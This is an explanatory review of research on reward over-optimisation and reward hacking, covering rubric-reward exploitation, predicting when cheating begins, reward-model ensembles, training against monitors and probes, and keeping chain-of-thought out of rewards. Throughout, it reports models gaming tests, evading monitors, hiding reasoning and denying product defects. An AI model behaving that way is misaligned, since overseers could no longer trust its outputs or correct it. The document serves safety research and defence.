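The peak is broad, so choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses only 5% of the gain in this example. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak. Whatever its constants, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

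Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, and the researchers acknowledge that it probably fails near that point.

The fall also shows that the proxy's errors were not both normally distributed and independent of the gold score. If they had been, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal cause, in which the optimised model writes answers unlike those the proxy learned from. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

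### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise, and β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models. They also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

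Gao and colleagues' finding about the KL penalty is their most relevant to current practice. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but their gold scores were no better. The penalty only made the policy stop changing sooner, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

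A KL divergence that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for another. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### The gold standard is also a model

Gao and colleagues used the output of a large reward model, itself a neural network, as the "truth". They measured the gap between this model and a small one, but the large model also differs from what people want. Human labellers, too, can prefer an answer that only looks right. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

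The two reward models may also share mistakes. If both overrate a confident tone, a policy can exploit this to raise both scores. The plot would then show improvement, so experiments of this kind can understate over-optimisation. The labels also contained unusually little noise, because the gold model's judgements were always consistent.

The rise and fall does not depend on one family of models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with open models, using a gold model with 6.7 billion parameters and a proxy with 1.3 billion.

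Overoptimisation can occur without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As they let the model move further from its starting point, this win rate rose and then fell. When they let it move a long way, it was often at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

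Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than either formula. Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters. The largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or none under one of the three methods. For DPO, neither the training loss nor the accuracy in ranking pairs of answers was closely related to the win rate, so the usual logged metrics would not have shown when to stop training.

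### A weak judge and an incomplete rubric

Developers can score answers to open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A second model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions. They also scored its answers with a panel of three stronger models from different companies, using the same rubrics. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. Others used GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92% of both.

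With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that, among the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. This share could have risen because genuine improvements had run out, but the medical model also got worse on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28%, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

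Using a better verifier did not fix the rubric. The panel's judges compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against answers from the original model. They preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

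About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The rubric left out much of what makes an answer good, and training then made some of those qualities worse. HealthBench rubrics are similarly unbalanced, with 76% of the weight on things an answer should contain, so we can't tell from a rising HealthBench score alone whether the answers improved.

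Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but that check doesn't cover its judgements of overall quality.

### When hacking begins

To tell when reward hacking starts, researchers need to know exactly what the flaw in the reward is. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) created the flaws themselves by adding a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's ordinary rubric score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature. They tested four features (particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise) on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset.

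The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover. Wang and colleagues defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which two quantities passed set thresholds: the gap between the full reward and the ordinary score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
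|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. On both datasets, a higher ratio was associated with an earlier onset, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the successful answers that contained it.

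Self-praise was more common in poor answers. It took hold last and did the most damage, so a late onset doesn't mean the problem is mild. Training without a bonus raised benchmark scores from 31.7 to 33.3 for instructions and from 42.8 to 47.4 for health. Two of the hacked health models still scored slightly higher than the untrained one, but they had lost most of the gain that training without a bonus would have brought.

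The onset steps depend partly on the choice of thresholds. For the format feature, the onset could be anywhere from step 301 to 443. The results also come from a single model with 4 billion parameters, and the "clean" score is another model's judgement.

How much damage was visible also depended on the test. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model compares pairs of answers, the instruction-following model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Yet it had the worst score of any model on the instruction-following benchmark. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model that judges Arena-Hard gives higher scores to answers with some of the learned habits. A team that ran only Arena-Hard would have concluded that the self-praising model was better.

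They also tested whether an AI agent could date the onset from sampled answers and rewards, without seeing the clean score. The agent compared answers from different stages of training, and its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases.

### Predicting the onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that how often a model cheats at the start of training doesn't reliably predict how soon it will cheat most of the time. They ran reinforcement learning 325 times on programming problems with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. Some models that initially cheated more often reached onset much later than models that cheated less. The same starting model could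 also reach onset at very different times, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests why the initial cheating rate is not enough. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. If one attempt cheats and the other seven pass honestly, all eight earn the same reward and training reinforces none of them. If the other seven fail, the cheating attempt has an advantage of about +2.6. Cheating on problems the model can't otherwise solve matters far more than cheating on easy ones, but the overall rate counts both the same.

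More attempts per problem also make a rare trick easier to find. If a model cheats once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts includes at least one cheat 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 includes one 6.2% of the time. Deng and colleagues found that cheating began earlier with more attempts per problem.

Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, keeps three probabilities for each problem: that the model solves it properly, that it cheats, and that it does something else. At each simulated step, it draws attempts from these probabilities and updates them using rules fitted to real runs. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the onset of cheating for eight new training recipes on the larger one. The typical error in the median onset was 11%. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 24%, because runs with identical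 settings vary a great deal by chance. They also used the simulator to choose an order of problems that let training continue 97% longer before cheating began.

This is useful for comparing recipes, but it requires a detector that recognises the cheating, so SimHack can't predict when a trick will first appear if nobody has labelled it.

### Better text, worse pictures

Image generation allows a different kind of second measure, because researchers have built many independent scores for pictures. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on one of two narrow rewards. One checks whether the words in a picture match the request, and the other, GenEval, checks properties such as the number and position of objects. They then scored the pictures on measures outside the reward, including HPSv3, a model of human preferences.

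| | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after training on text | GenEval | HPSv3 after training on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

Without a penalty, the score used in training rose substantially, but the pictures became less varied and worse by nearly every other measure. The only exceptions came after training on GenEval, when text accuracy and ClipScore (a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt) rose slightly.

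A fixed KL penalty protected quality but reduced the gain on the task. GARDO, the method that He and colleagues propose, applies the penalty only to suspicious pictures, the roughly 10% that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also replaces the reference model with the current policy from time to time, so that the penalty doesn't limit later progress, and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group.

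GARDO kept almost all of the gain on the trained tasks and lost much less quality, although the HPSv3 score after training on GenEval was still below the original model's. GARDO uses two of the other scores, Aesthetic and ImageReward, to find suspicious pictures, so good results on those two are weaker evidence than good results on HPSv3.

The benefit of the fixed penalty in the experiments by He and colleagues doesn't contradict the findings of Gao and colleagues. The experiments compared runs after the same number of steps, when the penalised runs had made less progress on the reward. Stopping an unpenalised run earlier might have produced similar pictures.

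### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

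Suppose five models score a bad answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score a good answer 2.8. The bad answer ranks higher by mean score, at 3.0 to 2.8. The good answer ranks higher by lowest score, at 2.8 to 2. It also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, at 2.8 to 1, because the bad answer's scores have a variance of 4.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average for single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

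Under reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which removed much of the gain. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, three reward models that shared one network and differed only in their final layer performed about as well as a full ensemble while using fewer computing resources.

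Ensembles can catch only the errors on which their members disagree. If the people who labelled the data preferred long answers, all five models will probably learn to prefer them too. If the gold model has learned the same preference, its scores may not reveal the error, so these experiments probably show ensembles at their best.

### Knowing when to stop

The training reward doesn't indicate when to stop training early. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had started to fall much earlier.

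The researchers propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the log-probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. Within each run, the signal had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The timing of the peak is better evidence than the correlation, which would be high for any two curves that rise and level off together. With the weak verifier, the signal and the panel's score both peaked in the middle of training, while the reward kept climbing.

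This signal measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself. With the strong verifier, the signal was still improving at the end of training, although judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

Fixing this requires changing the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly hides some of the criteria during training so that a policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. That should make individual criteria harder to exploit, but it can't penalise false statements if no criterion covers them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, which could add missing criteria if a person or model identifies them.

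## Experiments in which a monitor is part of training

Developers can use a monitor that detects cheating to train a model not to cheat. The simplest way is to subtract the monitor's score from the reward:

R_train = R_task − α × score

α sets the size of the penalty. If the monitor is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations, developers can also add α × score to the loss, so that training directly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the score. A gentler option, called screening, is to drop flagged attempts from training.

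Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task: an honest solution, a cheat that the monitor flags, a cheat that it misses, and a failure. The first three pass the tests and earn 1, but the flagged cheat loses 1, so the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Under GRPO the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so training reinforces the missed cheat as much as the honest solution.

Training against a monitor changes what a low flag rate means. Suppose a monitor never raises false alarms, caught 90% of cheating answers before training, and flags 1% of all answers afterwards. The model may now cheat in 1.1% of its answers, with the monitor still catching 90% of those, or it may cheat in 80% of its answers, with the monitor catching one in 80 of those. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so it can't show which has happened, just as a rising reward can't rule out over-optimisation.

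In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when a monitor found signs of misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. According to the summary in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026), such a penalty can remove the visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than it removes the misbehaviour. In several later experiments, models also learned to lower a monitor's score without changing the behaviour the monitor was supposed to detect.

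### The same readout for very different models

Zhou and Tao tested whether a low score after training is evidence about a model's behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python problems, each with one test visible to the model and two hidden tests. Only the visible test counted towards the reward, so the model could earn it by writing code that returned the expected answer for that test alone. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. The hidden tests had no effect on training, so they served as a held-out check.

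Before training, the researchers tested four monitors on 256 answers from an earlier run, half of them hacks, and required an AUROC of at least 0.65. A probe reached 0.775. Two other monitors cut the model's written reasoning short, made it answer immediately, and measured how often this answer matched its final one. A model that hacks can settle on its answer very early, so frequent matches are suspicious. SCL, which makes five cuts, reached 0.751. Cut, which needs less compute, makes one cut a quarter of the way through and reached 0.732. The fourth monitor, a language model that judged the text, scored 0.505, about the same as guessing, and the researchers dropped it.

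They then trained three models against each remaining monitor, changing only the random seed, which sets the program's random choices. The table shows the results after 120 steps for SCL, Cut and a run with no monitor. For the run with no monitor, the readout is the SCL score, measured afterwards.

| Monitor | Seed | Median readout | Hacks | Answers passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98.4% | 0% |
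| SCL | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| SCL | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| SCL | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| Cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| Cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| Cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median readout was zero in all six monitored runs, although the share of hacks ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. The mean readout was no more useful. It was between 0.014 and 0.019 in every SCL run. Among the three Cut runs, it was lowest in the run with the most hacks, at 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two.

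The SCL score was more informative when training had not put pressure on it. In the run without a monitor and the three runs with the probe, the median score was 1, and at least 95% of answers were hacks. No run combined a high score with little hacking, so a high score would still have been a good reason to suspect hacking.

Zhou and Tao set the penalty in a way that made a reading of zero easy to reach. They compared each attempt's score with the average of eight attempts at the same problem and penalised only those above it. If all eight score 1, none is penalised, but if one scores 0.25 and the rest score 0, that one receives a penalty of about 2.6. A penalty based on the absolute score might have produced different readings. The researchers acknowledge this, but point out that it doesn't explain why models that behaved so differently ended up with the same reading.

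The monitors may still have reduced hacking. All four runs without a working monitor ended in almost pure hacking, compared with three of the six trained against SCL or Cut. This is weak evidence, because if the monitors had no effect, the three better runs would still all fall among those six by chance one time in six. In the better runs, 70% to 79% of the answers that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the hacking runs.

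The better runs might also have deteriorated with more training. SCL's third run began its sustained decline into hacking at step 96, so it would have counted among the better runs if training had ended at step 90. The researchers also reran one Cut run after the first attempt produced a model that passed no visible tests.

### A probe read at the wrong position

The probe in the same study failed for an unrelated reason. Zhou and Tao had validated it on activations at the end of the model's code. During training, the software first added a short exchange in which the model confirmed that it had answered truthfully, then read the probe at the end of that exchange. The probe's score there was about 10⁻⁹ from the first recorded step to the last.

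A score this low has almost no effect on training. The penalty takes a billionth of a point off the reward. The term in the loss also has almost no gradient, because the slope of the probe's logistic curve is score × (1 − score), or about a billionth. The three models were in effect unmonitored, and 95% to 97% of their answers were hacks.

The low score would have looked like an excellent result in the log, but optimisation pressure did not cause it, since the score was already at its minimum when recording began. A team can catch this fault before training by running known hacks through the same software that will read the probe during training and checking that they score higher than honest answers. Because of this fault, the three runs provide no evidence about whether a working probe would have prevented the hacking.

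### Random errors and patterned errors

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested working monitors with ten seeds per setting. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to answer without written reasoning in three environments. In the first, it solved programming problems and could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. In the second, it gave medical advice and received partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the third, it wrote short biographies and was rewarded for detail as well as accuracy, so inventing facts could raise its reward.

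In the programming environment, every run without a monitor ended in hacking. The researchers then penalised answers flagged by either a probe or a large language model judge. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the final models solved about as many problems as the untrained one.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy by randomly flipping the true labels of answers. Those with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training, both in preventing hacking and in the model's final ability to solve problems.

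Part of the reason is that a random monitor makes every kind of cheating equally risky. Correct code earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and a flagged answer lost 3. Suppose an honest attempt solves the problem 35% of the time and the monitor is right 90% of the time. The average rewards are

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honesty earns more reward, and the model can't improve on 0.8 by cheating differently. If honest attempts succeed with probability s, honesty earns more reward than cheating whenever the monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2. For s = 0.35, the threshold is 82.5%. This is only a rough guide, because it predicts that cheating earns more under a 70% monitor, but that monitor did at least as well as the real ones.

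Now suppose a monitor also catches 90% of cheats at first, but always misses one kind and always catches the rest. Cheats still earn 0.8 on average, but the missed kind earns 3.5 and the others earn 0.5, so training will make the missed kind more common. If its odds relative to the other kinds doubled every ten steps, it would grow from 10% of cheats to 93% in 70 steps. The share of cheats caught would fall from 90% to 7%, even though the monitor had not changed. Systematic errors can therefore do more harm than random ones, even when there are fewer of them.

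Real monitors can't have perfectly random errors, because their outputs depend on an answer's features and they tend to make the same mistake on similar answers. The simulated monitors also used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have. The simulated monitors therefore show what an ideal monitor of a given accuracy could achieve. Wong and colleagues made this comparison only in the programming environment.

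### Why accuracy before training predicted little

An accuracy figure measures how often a monitor is wrong, but doesn't show whether its errors share a pattern. It also applies only to the answers in the test set, and training changes the answers a model gives. In the biography environment, the probe caught 68% of the bad answers in the data used to build it, but only about 30% of those that appeared once hacking became common. A larger test set would help only if it included the kind of cheating that later becomes common, and it could easily miss a kind that is rare before training.

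Wong and colleagues tried four language models as judges. The four performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 as judge, compared with 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

Adding a second judge may not provide an independent check either. In three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by between 30% and 34%. The other judges evidently shared many of its weaknesses. Hidden tests of the code don't share these weaknesses in the same way, because they run the program, and how convincing the answer looks doesn't affect the result.

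### Settings that produced honest models

Training against a monitor has also produced honest models. In *The obfuscation atlas*, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of both the KL penalty and the penalty from a probe. According to Zhou and Tao, who adapted their programming environment from this work, the outcomes ranged from models that evaded the probe to honest models, which appeared when both penalties were strong enough.

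Zhou and Tao used a KL weight of only 0.0001, a setting in which Taufeeque and colleagues had often seen hacking and evasion. Zhou and Tao's results therefore don't show what would happen with a stronger KL penalty. One plausible reason the penalty helps is that it keeps the model's answers similar to those on which researchers validated the probe. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty was no better than stopping early, but they were optimising against a learned reward, without a separate penalty for misbehaviour.

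Wong and colleagues got their best results with a probe when they trained it on the behaviour it had to detect. They built the probe from answers collected in three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe's penalty. None of the three repeated runs ended in hacking. To look for evasion, they compared the probe's scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's, and found an average difference of zero.

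The same probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with new seeds, but in those runs its scores were 0.32 lower on the trained model's activations. The difference was similar (0.24) for the ordinary probe, which had failed to prevent hacking. The models with new seeds were behaving well, but the probe had become a less reliable detector and might have missed any cheating that began later. Running training once without a monitor and then repeating it with the same seed would avoid this problem, but Wong and colleagues think it would usually cost too much.

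Penalties that were larger relative to the rest of the reward prevented more hacking (the correlation was −0.65), but they were also associated, more weakly, with more evasion of probes. With the largest penalty proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Very small penalties did nothing to stop the models from cheating. Screening completely avoided the change in probe scores, although some of those runs still ended in hacking.

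Easier training problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest set ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hardest. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that cheating gets the most reinforcement on problems a model can't otherwise solve.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the alarm threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a better judge or screening with the probe. In the medical environment, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Only the probe lowered performance, by 1.2 points. For biographies, hacking fell by 86.2 points with the judge but only 9 with the probe. These results come from one small model that didn't write out its reasoning, so they don't show whether the same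 changes would work for a monitor that reads reasoning.

### Restoring informative reasoning

If training has made a model's reasoning less informative, further training may be able to reverse this. One approach rewards the model when a monitor judges it correctly, but earlier work found only limited and inconsistent gains from this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead reward reasoning that helps predict the answer, and use no monitor during training.

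For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. The reward for one pair is

(1 / answer length) × log(p_own / p_average)

where p_own is the probability of the answer given its own reasoning, and p_average is its average probability given each piece of reasoning in the group. Suppose there are four pieces, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.275 and the logarithm is 1.07, so the reasoning says a lot about which answer will follow. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the logarithm is zero. The researchers also cap the highest rewards, so that training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

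A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code. Anwar and colleagues therefore constrain how much the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning can change, which makes it harder for the model to give old words new meanings.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hide its hacking of programming tests while being trained against a monitor. A separate monitor then read the model's reasoning. In the table, recall is the share of hacks that this monitor flagged.

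| | Hacks | Solutions passing hidden tests | Recall | False alarms among non-hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward and constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Multiplying the average hack rate by the average share of hacks the monitor missed shows that undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all answers to 17% with the constraint and 5% without it. But without the constraint, only a quarter of the alarms would be correct, compared with 78% with it, and the model solved far fewer problems. Even with the constraint, the monitor missed most of the remaining hacks.

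The method had a larger effect on recall in a model that had learned concealment in another way. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, synthetic documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and then described a monitor that would read its reasoning. This training did not penalise the reasoning. In test conversations about a defective product, the model denied the defect 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After training with the new reward and the constraint, denials fell to 24.5% and recall rose to 93.1%. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of these conversations to under 2%.

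Recall alone would have been misleading here. Before the model read any of the documents, the monitor's recall was 0%, the worst figure in the experiment. But the model denied defects in only 0.7% of cases at that point, so there were very few denials to catch. The rise to 93.1% may also have happened partly because the denials that remained were more obvious than those that disappeared.

Anwar and colleagues also tested models that hadn't learned to conceal anything. One had been trained for shorter reasoning, which made its reasoning less complete and harder to follow. On a set of difficult science questions, the new training recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. For a model that hadn't been trained for shorter reasoning either, the new training improved predictions of unsafe answers on three safety benchmarks, both by monitors reading the reasoning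 and by a probe reading activations. The researchers haven't yet shown whether these gains survive further training, especially training that again puts pressure on a monitor.

### Keeping reasoning out of the reward

OpenAI wants to keep models' written reasoning useful by not training on judgements of it. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it recommended in guidelines published on 29 September 2026 that automated graders not see a model's reasoning. Graders would still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and live monitors would still look for dangerous actions. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning.

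The case for leaving reasoning out of the reward is that reasoning can reveal things the answer doesn't. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argued that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If reasoning doesn't affect the reward, a model gains nothing directly by making it look innocent, so reading it remains a useful held-out check. The drawback is that developers can't use what they find in the reasoning to correct the model during training, even when the model openly plans to cheat.

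Companies have found the rule hard to follow. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes several accidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI later found that some of its graders had seen the reasoning of recent models during training. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have made the models much harder to monitor.

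Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Showing the reasoning to the graders had no measurable effect on the rewards they gave, and OpenAI's overall measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant. But the review points out that these averages could miss a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the attempts these graders scored, and they lowered the reward only in those attempts. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders scored 1.5% of attempts, so this would affect 15 attempts in a million (the review prints a figure ten times higher). The model could learn to stop mentioning the desire without any visible change in the average reward or monitorability score.

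The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements like this at around 3%. OpenAI had also run experiments in which larger numbers of graded samples did not change various features of a model's reasoning. That is good evidence about those features, but training may change others more quickly, such as whether the model mentions a rare goal.

A stronger objection is that the rule of keeping reasoning away from graders may not be enough. Redwood Research warns that training on answers can also change the reasoning that comes before them, and that new models may inherit uninformative reasoning when they learn from the outputs of older ones. Either effect could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. Zhou and Tao cite an experiment in which training on outputs alone made reasoning less revealing, even on other tasks. Developers who follow the rule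 therefore still need to test whether reasoning remains informative.

It is also unclear whether all training on reasoning is harmful. Anwar and colleagues' method deliberately changes the reasoning, but it doesn't penalise any particular content and uses no monitor. They present it as an addition to protecting reasoning from direct pressure. The method would break a rule against any optimisation of reasoning, but not a rule against showing reasoning to graders.

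Neither rule can protect reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text (The Next Web, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). That November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on monitoring alone.

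## Audits of benchmark scores and capability measures

Developers decide how to release and restrict a model partly by its benchmark scores. A score can mislead for four reasons:

- *Faulty items*: the benchmark marks some right answers wrong, or some wrong answers right.
- *Contamination*: the model saw test items or their solutions in training, so it can remember an answer instead of working it out.
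- *Gaming by the model*: the model earns credit during the test without doing the task, for example by finding the answer key.
- *Selection by the developer*: the developer tunes the model or the test setup to raise the score, or tries several versions and publishes the best result.

Faulty items can make a benchmark score misleading even when nobody is trying to raise it. Contamination may also be accidental, since developers train on public code and many benchmarks are drawn from it. Selecting for high scores is a form of optimisation pressure, and so is training that teaches models to game tests.

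A suspicious score alone rarely shows which of these caused it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the same point about Manheim and Garrabrant's four causes of Goodhart effects in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. Each diagnosis therefore needs evidence of the underlying mechanism.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Each problem in the benchmark SWE-bench is a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests. It passes if the tests for the fix now succeed and the older tests still do. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems, and in August 2024 it published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that passed the review.

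The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out why, OpenAI examined the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious faults. In 49 of them the tests required details of one particular solution, in 26 the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention, and the other seven had assorted faults.

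OpenAI deliberately examined the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they might also accept wrong ones.

Tests that reject correct code should make scores too low, but a model that has memorized the original solution may still pass them. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would be close to that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django, the project in question, had added this parameter around version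 4.1.

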